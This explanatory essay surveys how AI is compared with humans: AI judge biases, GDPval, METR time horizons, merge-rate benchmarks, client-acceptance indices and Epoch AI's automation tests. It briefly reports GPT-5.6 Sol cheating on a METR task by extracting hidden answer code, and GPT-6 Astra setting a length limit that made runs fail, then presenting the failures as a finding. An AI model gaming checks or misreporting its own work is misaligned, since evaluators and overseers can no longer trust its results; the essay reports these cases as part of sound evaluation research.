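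The experts' ratings and the automatic measures both favored the human stories, which is some evidence that those stories really were more original. It is not conclusive, because there were only two experts and the automatic measures are crude. To measure surprise, for example, the researchers calculated how far apart in meaning the words in each sentence were, and then how much this figure changed from one sentence to the next. A story that jumped between topics for no reason could score well. They measured novelty as the difference between a story's average word distance and the average for all the stories. The formula ignores whether the story is above or below that average, so a story could count as novel because its words were unusually closely related.

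The human writers were not professionals, and the 60 models ranged from small to large. The study is more useful as evidence about judges than as a measure of how well the best AI writes today.

### How to test an AI judge

The basic test of an AI judge is to give it the same texts as a panel of people, then compare how often it agrees with them to how often they agree with each other. If two experts choose the same story 75% of the time, an AI judge that agrees with each of them 73% of the time predicts one expert's choice nearly as well as the other expert does. If the experts agree 95% of the time, an AI judge with the same 73% agreement is a much worse predictor than the other expert.

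Overall agreement can hide particular biases, so researchers also test for these separately:

- **Order.** Some AI judges favour the text that they see first, or the one they see second. To measure this, researchers show each pair in both orders. If a judge picks story A 80% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the average of 65% is a fair estimate of its preference for A, and the order is worth 15 points.
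- **Length.** Researchers can pad a text with words that add nothing and see whether its mark rises. This is harder to correct than order, because a longer story may really be better.
- **Own style.** A judge may favour text that resembles its own. Suppose an AI judge gives its own model's stories 8 out of 10 and another model's 7, while readers give them 7.2 and 7.0. The judge's gap is 1 point and the readers' is 0.2, which suggests a bias of 0.8.

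A common precaution is to tell the judge to avoid these faults. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) instructs an AI judge of translations to ignore the candidates' order, labels and length. This is easy to do, but only a test can show whether the judge complied. Swapping the candidates' order is more dependable because it cancels the effect of order bias even if the judge has it.

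The story experiment is evidence that AI judges have a length bias on creative work, but weaker evidence that they favour their own style. Non-experts preferred the AI stories too, so the AI judges may have shared a popular taste. Haverals and Martin's experiment also casts doubt on a preference for their own style, since the models did not favour GPT-4's passages when they saw no authors' names.

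Results from translation in 2026 are mixed. *North Small Translate* (2026) reports that older trained metrics such as MetricX no longer match human judgement well, and that the strongest general language models are much better evaluators. This is a good reason to use an AI judge instead of BLEU or MetricX when no human judges are available.

But a capable AI judge can still misrank human work. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an AI judge that ranked the entries in that year's evaluation without a reference translation. Human corrections of machine output had an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, while human translations from scratch averaged 13.3. The paper suggests that the judge may reward polish, or that it may favour translations that stay close to the source's structure and penalise the freer choices people make when translating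 from scratch.

The paper left the question to the human evaluation. Kanojia and colleagues report that translation from scratch had the highest average score there. The two rankings are not directly comparable, because one averages ranks across languages and the other averages scores across passages. Still, the contrast makes it hard to believe that the translations from scratch lacked polish, and it supports the second explanation. Anyone who relied on this judge alone would have wrongly concluded that a dozen or so systems had outperformed human translators.

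WMT (2026) still has people evaluate the systems, and using AI judges seems most defensible when people make the final decision. In 2025, for instance, the organisers used automatic scores to choose which systems people would evaluate. This could still exclude a good system that had a poor automatic score.

### Sameness across many stories

Blind comparisons of single texts don't measure variety, because a judge who reads one story at a time cannot tell whether a hundred others are just like it. A reader might reasonably find a story about a clockmaker in a bustling city original, then change their mind after reading four more about clockmakers. Variety matters to anyone who publishes or reads many stories.

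Ismayilzada and colleagues measured it in two ways. First, they counted repeated phrases. No five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the stories by people. In the AI stories, which numbered at most 240, "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times and "in the heart of a" appeared 20 times.

The second was to measure how far each story was in meaning from the others that used the same three words:

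diversity of a story = average of (1 − similarity) between it and every other story in the set

Ismayilzada and colleagues calculated similarity with a language model that represents a whole text as a list of numbers, so two stories could count as similar without sharing phrases. They found that stories by sixty people were more diverse on both measures than stories by sixty AI models. Each AI story in a set came from a different model, so the lower diversity was not due to one model repeating itself.

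The gap in variety might be smaller with better instructions. Every model received the same prompt, while each person drew on different experiences. A publisher could ask a model for sixty different settings and narrators, and the stories would probably vary more. To test whether that closes the gap, judges would have to compare whole collections with equal numbers of stories from people and from AI. This would take much more reading than comparing single stories, and length could influence an AI judge more when the set of texts is longer.

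## How is AI compared with professionals on open-ended work?

Paid work usually produces something that another person has to use, such as a budget, a legal brief or a change to a computer program. Researchers compare AI with professionals on such work in four main ways: experts compare the results blind, researchers measure how long a task the AI can manage, the person responsible for the work decides whether to accept it, or judges who already assess people's work also assess the AI's. A model can look close to the professional standard by one method and far below it by another.

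### Blind comparison by experts

The best-known comparison across occupations is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, OpenAI chose the occupations that earn the most in total wages and consist mostly of work on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. The average task takes a professional seven hours, and the longest take weeks.

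For 220 of these tasks, which OpenAI has published, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's deliverable with the professional's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model did every task three times, and three experts graded each result, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

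That figure includes ties, so it is a little further from parity than it looks. If 10% of the comparisons were ties, the model would have won 37.6% and lost 52.4%. Two equally good professionals with the same share of ties would each win or tie 55% of the time.

The expert graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. If they had only two options and chose each equally often, this would be a kappa of 0.42, close to the 0.41 for the trained readers judging prompted AI prose. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, but Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for them.

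The comparison was not perfectly blind either, because graders could pick up clues to who wrote each response. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Readers of fiction judge a text differently when they think they know who wrote it, and expert graders may do the same.

Models most often lost because they had not fully followed the instructions. GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. A general instruction to check its own work and a better technical set-up improved its results, and the instruction alone raised its win rate by about 5 percentage points. A low score can therefore partly reflect how little effort went into setting up the model.

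GDPval's most important limit is that each request contains everything the worker needs to know. In an office, much of the work is finding out what the client wants and which files matter, and the models did worse when the researchers gave them less context. GDPval also leaves out tasks that depend on confidential data, proprietary software or conversations with colleagues.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time professionals could save by trying the model first and doing the job themselves if the result was not good enough. Suppose a job takes seven hours, checking the AI's version takes one, and that version is usable 47.6% of the time. The expected time is 1 + 0.524 × 7, or about 4.7 hours, which saves a third of the time. If the AI's version is usable only 10% of the time, the expected time is 7.3 hours, so the professional would be faster working without the AI. This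 calculation assumes that the professional notices every unusable result, and only trials of people working with AI can test that assumption.

### Newer models and harder tasks

The models in the original GDPval study date from 2024 and 2025. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 was still ahead of the newer Claude Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA, a version of the test that ranks models by how a judge rates their deliverables. This ranking does not show how either model compares with a professional.

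In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think GDPval chose its occupations the wrong way. They expect the strongest models to matter most in a few demanding fields, so they built a test of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%.

These tasks are much harder than those behind the 47.6% figure, and the scores are not win rates against a professional. In law and finance, for example, a deliverable either passes or fails. The lower scores therefore do not show that AI has become worse. Safety filters also lowered some models' totals by stopping them from attempting certain tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment. The choice of fields makes sense for tracking the strongest models, but the results are not much of a guide to ordinary office work.

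### Time as a common scale

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. This puts a three-second question and an eight-hour project on one scale. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) builds the scale from 170 tasks in software and AI research. One of the shortest, picking out a particular type of file from a list of four, takes 3 seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the longest, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes 8 hours. The researchers collected more than 800 timed attempts by professionals, totaling 2,529 hours, and used the average (geometric mean) time of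 the successful attempts as the length of each task. They estimated the length of tasks that had no successful attempts.

Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. A program scored the results, and the researchers converted every score into a success or a failure, using a threshold based on human performance. They fitted a logistic curve to these results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

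Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula, with the task as the opponent. A task that takes people longer counts as a stronger opponent.

Suppose a model succeeds in 77% of its attempts at half-hour tasks and in 23% of its attempts at eight-hour tasks. Eight hours is four doublings of half an hour, and the two success rates are equally far from 50%, so the curve crosses 50% after two doublings, which puts the model's horizon at two hours. β is about 0.6, close to the average that METR found. On the same curve, the model has an 80% success rate on tasks of about 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

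A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time on test tasks that take a person two hours. The model itself may finish such a task in five minutes. The result applies to tasks like those in the test, not to everything a person can do in two hours.

The horizon of the best models grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a revised set of tasks, and the results were mostly within the earlier margins of error. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, was about 12 hours. However, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

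### Whose time, and which tasks

How long a task takes depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues tested a few repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratio applied to all tasks, a two-hour horizon measured in contractors' time would be 7 to 24 minutes in maintainers' time. The published horizons therefore compare AI with a skilled newcomer, and an employer who wants to replace someone with years of experience on a project should expect AI to manage shorter tasks than those horizons suggest.

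Failed human attempts raise a similar problem. If each attempt at a task takes an hour and half of all people fail, one success takes an average of two hours of human work, but METR's original method records one hour. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the estimated pace of improvement is more reliable than the estimate of any one model's horizon.

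Making a task ten times longer adds more difficulty for AI at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of the time humans need. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

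Most of the tasks also have results that a program can check, unlike much professional work. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for "messiness", which includes whether the situation changes while the worker is busy. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on both.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

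*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real work are far shorter than benchmark scores suggest. At an 80% success rate, the horizon Naam projected from benchmark scores was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported for its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The size of this gap is uncertain because the longer horizons were projected from another index, not measured by METR. But shorter horizons on real work are consistent with METR's findings about messy tasks and experienced insiders.

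### Other kinds of work, and driving

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to nine existing benchmarks. Many publish only an overall score for each model, which is not enough to fit both h and β. For those, METR set β to 0.6 and searched for the horizon that would produce the model's score, given the estimated lengths of the tasks. The results are rougher than the original ones, and many of the human times are estimates. For MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, one METR researcher timed their own attempts at 28 questions.

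For models up to about mid-2025, horizons ranged from 50 minutes to 200 or more in science questions, mathematics contests and programming, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter in tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, but they grew at a similar rate. Inaccurate mouse clicks may be one reason they were shorter, since these occurred in more than 75% of a sample of failures on one such test.

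The method works only where tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, and METR found that this does not hold for questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from these scores suggests that it would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes, which is not a useful description of its ability. A question about a long video may concern only a few moments of it. The price of freelance programming jobs did not predict whether AI could complete them either.

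METR needed a different method for driving because driving does not divide into separate tasks with a length and a pass mark. The second hour of a drive is usually no harder than the first, but it gives the driver more time to make a mistake. METR therefore counted an hour of driving without a human takeover as success at an hour-long task. It took the average distance between takeovers in Teslas from a website that combines owners' reports with data from apps. It then gave city and highway miles equal weight and converted distance to time by assuming 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways.

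If takeovers happen at a constant average rate, with k minutes between them on average, the probability of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). This equals 50% when

t = k × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 × k

A car that averages 100 minutes between takeovers has a 50% horizon of about 69 minutes. The horizon doubled roughly every 20 months, much more slowly than in software.

This result is weaker evidence about driving than the software horizons are about programming, because it has the usual faults of takeover counts, and owners may switch the driving software on only where they trust it. Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, as METR notes, but does not publish the data the method requires. Also, an hour on the software scale is the time a skilled person needed to solve a problem, while an hour on the driving scale is only the time the trip takes.

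### Code that passes tests and code that people merge

The people who maintain a software project, its maintainers, decide which changes to accept. Automated tests are a convenient but imperfect substitute for their judgement. Suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February 2028. A programmer could fix how it handles leap years or add a special case for that date. If the test checks only that date, both changes pass, but a maintainer would reject the second because the program would crash again in 2032.

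SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives AI models bug reports from real open-source projects and runs tests on their repairs. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a summary of METR's research, human maintainers rejected half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. Their reasons included poor code quality and breaches of the project's conventions. If a model passed the tests on 80% of the bugs and maintainers rejected half of those repairs, it would have acceptable repairs for 40% of the bugs.

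Cognition, which makes AI programming tools, built a benchmark around this stricter standard. *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) grades AI-written code changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). On the hardest part of the earlier version, Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 5.7%, according to Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained*. The two Fable scores come from different sets of tasks, so the difference between them does not measure how much the models improved.

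A score of 49.1% is also hard to interpret without a human baseline. Maintainers often send back changes by experienced programmers, at least in their first version. The model's score would be about 70% of the human rate if maintainers merged 70% of such changes, but only about half if they merged 95%.

### Work that a client would accept

The client who pays for a freelance project is its natural judge. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which covers projects in architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and other fields. Human evaluators compare the AI's deliverable with a paid professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The index measures the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

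When the index came out, the best AI agent reached that standard on 2.5% of projects. Later results were 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Mowshowitz reports another large gain for Fable 5.2, which trailed Opus 5.5 on GDPval-AA. So a model can improve greatly on whole projects without producing the deliverables a judge likes best on shorter tasks.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both judge AI against a professional's deliverable, yet the best early result was 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of work each one tests. A freelance project may require a working 3D model or a finished animation, and the client can't use a file that doesn't open, however good the idea behind it. The gap is a reason not to quote either number as the share of human work that AI can do.

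### Using judges who already assess people

Some professions and competitions already have judges who apply agreed criteria, and researchers can ask them to judge AI's work too. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, official judges graded AI solutions by the criteria they used for contestants. Each of the six problems was worth up to seven points, and Google DeepMind's system scored 35 out of 42, just enough for a gold medal.

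This arrangement relied on a marking practice that the Olympiad had refined over decades, with criteria that nobody had designed with AI in mind. It also showed where the AI's score ranked among those of hundreds of contestants who had worked on the same problems. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) proposes extending the idea to research prizes, law journals and short-story contests.

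The idea will work less well where judges disagree more. Mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof has a gap, but two editors may reasonably disagree about which article to publish. A single success may also reflect many attempts. If each AI-written article had a 5% chance of acceptance, someone who submitted 50 of them would have a 92% chance of getting at least one published. Readers would learn little from a headline about that article unless it also gave the number of rejections.

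Many jobs have no contest or journal whose judges could assess AI's work. CRUX, a collaboration of researchers, evaluates AI in real settings where nobody can define success neatly or grade it automatically. It also collects earlier one-off experiments, such as one in which Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand over their own work to AI. Ho's tasks included rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model and writing a publishable article about a dataset. These experiments are realistic, but each covers only a few tasks, and other researchers cannot easily repeat them with newer models.

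Kirgis and colleagues used a similar approach to test AI agents on AI research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions that other researchers had already worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A test that checked only whether the code ran could have counted both as successes. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate. Researchers who have reached their own answer may be demanding judges, but they are also unusually well placed to see whether an experiment answers the question.

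### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI has since turned Ho's experiment into a regular evaluation that holds AI to the standards the organisation sets for its own employees. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each task had a rubric listing the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet.

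Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts this as failure, because Epoch AI would reject or revise every deliverable if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' output so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 designed a chart so crowded that it communicated little, although it had many examples of Epoch AI's style to follow.

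An average rubric score can be much higher than the share of work that is usable. Suppose a task has ten essential requirements and a model meets each with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. Its average score is 95%, but only about 60% of its deliverables meet all ten (0.95^10). The requirements it misses may also be the hardest. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out.

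The newest models still fall short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these two models and four others in November, and none met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index at the time, so the highest general benchmark scores did not guarantee acceptable work at the organisation that publishes the index.

This evidence comes from one small employer, and the choice of tasks makes AI look somewhat worse than it is across the whole job. The researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If researchers drop tasks once AI can do them, the average score on the remaining tasks can stay low while AI takes over more of the work.

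### One consultant's report, four verdicts

Suppose a furniture retailer asks a consulting firm whether to close one of its warehouses. An AI writes a clear, attractive report that answers every question in the brief. It correctly calculates that closing the northern warehouse would save £2 million a year, and recommends closing it. But the retailer's chief executive has promised the northern staff that their jobs are safe until 2029. The firm's partner in charge heard about the promise in a meeting, and nobody wrote it in the brief.

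| Method | What counts as success | Possible verdict on the AI's report |
|---|---|---|
| Blind expert comparison | Experts prefer it to a consultant's report or rate the two equally | Success: the experts know only the brief and like the clearer charts |
| Time horizon | It passes a fixed check on a task of known length | Success: the calculated saving is correct, on a task that took a consultant 40 hours |
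| Acceptance by the person responsible | The partner would send it to the client | Failure: the main recommendation would break a promise |
| Existing human judging | It meets the standard that the firm's reviewers apply to junior consultants | Mixed: high marks for analysis, low marks for understanding the client |

The verdicts could also be reversed. Suppose the AI had attended the meeting and written a plain two-page memo that mentioned the promise and advised the retailer to sublet part of the warehouse instead. The partner might send it to the client that afternoon. Experts who knew only the brief might prefer a consultant's fuller report, and a program that checked for a saving of £2 million would mark the memo as a failure.

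The partner's verdict is the most relevant of the four for a firm deciding whether to let AI write its reports. But it reflects one person's standards and takes hours of that person's expensive time for every report. The fixed check is more useful to a researcher comparing this year's models with last year's, because it costs little to repeat and applies the same standard each time, though it cannot detect the broken promise.

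## Which comparisons will get harder, and which easier?

Comparisons between AI and people are getting harder on long, open-ended work. Timing people on it takes weeks, few tests are still too hard for the best models, and judges can miss mistakes in work they couldn't do themselves. Comparisons are getting easier in driving, as driverless cars cover more miles, and in the part of mathematics where a computer can check the proofs. In teaching and several other fields, researchers also study whether people do better with AI than without it.

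### Timing people on long tasks

METR measures AI by the length of task it can complete, and it pays its human testers at least $50 an hour (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). If ten people each attempted a 40-hour task, they would work 400 hours and earn at least $20,000. If half of the attempts failed, METR would need about twenty, costing $40,000 at the minimum rate, to get ten completion times. The 2,529 hours that people worked for METR's original study would cover only six tasks of this length with ten attempts each.

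Timing one person instead of ten would cut the cost by 90%, but the result would be much less reliable. ErnestScribbler found that if the human times are wrong by as much as people usually differ from one another, a model's time horizon changes by a factor of 2.3. If people's times on one task typically differ from the average by that factor, a task that takes 40 hours on average might take one person 17 hours and another 92. The average of ten people's times would typically be wrong by a factor of only 2.3^(1/√10), or about 1.3.

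Recruitment may be a bigger obstacle than money. Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers for tasks that last several weeks, because many would have to leave their jobs. Researchers therefore often estimate the human time instead. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* cites a test by Epoch AI in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics program by itself. Epoch AI believes, without having measured it, that the job would take a human engineer weeks.

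*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in METR's latest set of tasks are also estimates. If these estimates are too high for the longest tasks, the newest models will appear to have improved faster than they have. ErnestScribbler raises a possible bias in the other direction. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional. METR has not published the data needed to check this.

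### Too few tasks that the best models fail

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR's February 2026 progress report already described the larger set as nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from roughly 5 to 66 hours.

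A simplified example shows why the interval is so wide. Suppose a model completes 5 of 10 tasks that each take a person 16 hours. Its true success rate on such tasks could be from about 19% to 81%, which on METR's usual curve corresponds to horizons from about 3 to 87 hours. If the model completed 20 of 40 such tasks, the range would shrink to between 7 and 35 hours. But timing ten people on each of the 40 tasks would cost at least $320,000.

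There are so few long tasks that a single one can change an estimate substantially. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Choices in the analysis also have a larger effect. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, the estimated horizons of recent AI models fell by up to 20%, while those of older ones changed less. This correction probably explains why Becker's figure of 14.5 hours is higher than the later estimate of 12.

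Ordinary tests have a similar problem at the top of their scale. Lee notes that about 6.5% of the questions on the academic exam MMLU contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating. The leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and the differences between them could be due to chance.

In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks but described the abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure". Faisal reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

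The noise is a bigger problem for comparing two recent models than for seeing the long-term trend. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 3 hours in August 2025. Even if a working week overstated the latest horizon by a factor of 2.3, the true figure would be about 17 hours, still several times GPT-5's. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, gave only a 20% chance that the longest horizon would exceed about 40 hours by the end of the year.

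### Judges who miss mistakes

Judges may miss errors in work by a person or AI more capable than they are. Suppose that 40% of an AI's reports and 20% of professionals' reports contain a serious error. If judges catch 80% of the professionals' errors but only 20% of the AI's, which are subtler, they will find errors in 16% of the professionals' reports and 8% of the AI's. The AI's reports will seem half as likely to contain a serious error when they are actually twice as likely to. Adding judges helps only if they notice errors that the others miss.

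A judge doesn't always need to be as skilled as the person or AI being judged. A weak chess player can see who won, and a patient can usually tell whether the pain has gone. A less skilled judge has the most trouble when they have to assess the work by reading it, as with a legal argument or a research plan, and no later event will soon show how good it was.

Automatic checks can also miss cheating by a capable model. METR (2026) found more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

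| Treatment of attempts that involved cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, even though they are all based on the same attempts by the model. The usual rule is the fairest for measuring whether a model can do the task as set, but it depends on finding the cheating, because any that is missed counts as success. METR uses AI and keyword searches to find suspicious attempts, which several people then review.

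### People in the baseline who use AI

A human baseline usually measures people working without AI, but such baselines are becoming harder to arrange. *WeirdML Time Horizons* notes that METR let people use AI on one group of research-engineering tasks. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours without AI and four hours with it. A model that succeeds in half its attempts at the task has a time horizon of eight hours by the first baseline and four hours by the second.

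Comparing a model with people who use AI can also hide the model's progress. Suppose a model's horizon, measured by how long tasks take unaided people, rises from 10 to 40 hours in a year. If people start using AI that year and it halves the time they need, the horizon measured against them rises only from 10 to 20 hours, which is one doubling instead of two.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers with experience of experiments in which people use AI. One contrasted these experiments with drug trials, where people who do not receive the drug usually have no other way to get it. But someone asked to work without AI can open a chatbot in another window. Another researcher warned that gradual changes in the reference point could obscure a large change in what AI can do.

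People working without AI are a better baseline for comparing this year's AI with last year's. But an employer needs to know whether a system could outperform its staff when they work with the AI they already use.

### The outlook for six kinds of work

Games have an agreed outcome and equal conditions, are easy to repeat, and offer rated opponents at a range of skill levels. No open-ended work has all four of these features, but some kinds are getting closer to having them.

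| Work | Agreed outcome | Delay | Agreement between judges | Ease of repetition | Expected direction | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Yes for crashes, no for courtesy | None for a crash, years for enough deaths | Hardly needed for airbags | Easy with a large fleet | Easier | Inference from growing mileage |
| Creative writing | No | Minutes for a passage, hours for a novel | Low among general readers, higher among trained ones | Cheap to generate, costly to read | Harder for whole books | Inference from reading costs |
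| Software | Yes for narrow tests, less so for quality | Minutes to years | High for tests, lower for quality | Cheap for AI, costly for people | Harder for long projects | METR and Lee |
| Scientific research | Partly | Months to decades | Often low | Costly | Harder, except for checkable proofs | Inference |
| Medicine | Often, once the disease or recovery is clear | Days to decades | Varies by condition | Easy with stored cases, hard with treatment | Easier for some diagnoses, harder for treatment | Inference |
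| Teaching | Yes for a test, no for education as a whole | Weeks to decades | High for tests, lower for lessons | Slow, because each trial needs new classes | Easier for short-term gains, little change for lasting ones | Inference |

Driving comparisons will get more precise as crashes accumulate. Waymo's roughly 182 injury crashes give its rate a chance error of about 7%, and four times the mileage at the same rate would halve that. With more miles, there will also be enough deaths to compare. More miles won't fix the other weaknesses, such as the lack of a scale that ranks ordinary drivers by skill. The human baseline is also likely to change as more human drivers get help from software that brakes automatically.

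In creative writing, models can produce more text at little cost, but people still need hours to read a novel. The conditions for comparing people with AI are also unlikely to become more equal, because many writers now work with AI. More than half of the entries in the 2024 student competition in Santa Barbara were written by people and AI together, which leaves fewer stories written by people alone.

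Software comparisons should remain easy for small repairs that a test can check. Lee expects them to be difficult for projects that take weeks or months, where goals change and people may disagree about whether the result is good. Employers already struggle to judge human workers on such projects. Naam argues that the gap between real work and benchmark projections is growing, because the horizon on OpenAI's own work rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those projections implied.

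A scientific discovery can take decades to prove important. Peer reviewers give a verdict sooner, but they often disagree. In 2014 the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 43 of them. Because the conference rejected most papers, the committees would often have agreed by chance, and the kappa, which corrects for this, was only roughly 0.25. Research teams also rarely work under equal conditions, because one may have more laboratory time or computing power than another.

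METR's judgement tasks show how coarse such measurements can be. Staff judged whether the AI-designed tests were above or below a bar. Faisal reports that every model was "clearly below the bar" a year ago and that Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar", although METR still found none of the designs useful. These ratings suggest improvement but don't measure how far a model is from a good researcher.

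In medicine, AI and doctors should be easier to compare on reading scans than on choosing treatments. Hospitals can show both the same stored scans and check their answers against later biopsies, so the conditions are equal and the test is easy to repeat. Treatment decisions are harder to compare because one patient cannot receive two complete courses of treatment from the same starting point. Researchers need many patients and sometimes years of follow-up.

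The lasting effects of teaching also take time to appear, and two classes are rarely equal. Researchers can account for differences between classes by assigning many of them at random and giving them all the same test, but they still have to wait to see lasting effects.

AI may improve fastest at the kinds of work where it is easiest to compare with humans. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for success, has driven gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. The method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. If AI does improve fastest on easily measured tasks, an average over those tasks will tend to overstate progress across all work.

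### Mathematics with a computer as the judge

A computer-checked proof gives part of mathematics a result as clear as checkmate. The author writes every step in a formal language such as Lean, and a program verifies that each follows from the rules. The check takes almost no effort to repeat, and it works even if the author is more able than the people reading the proof.

Computer checking can find mistakes in proofs that expert readers missed. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which is about 15,000 pages long. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced it in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

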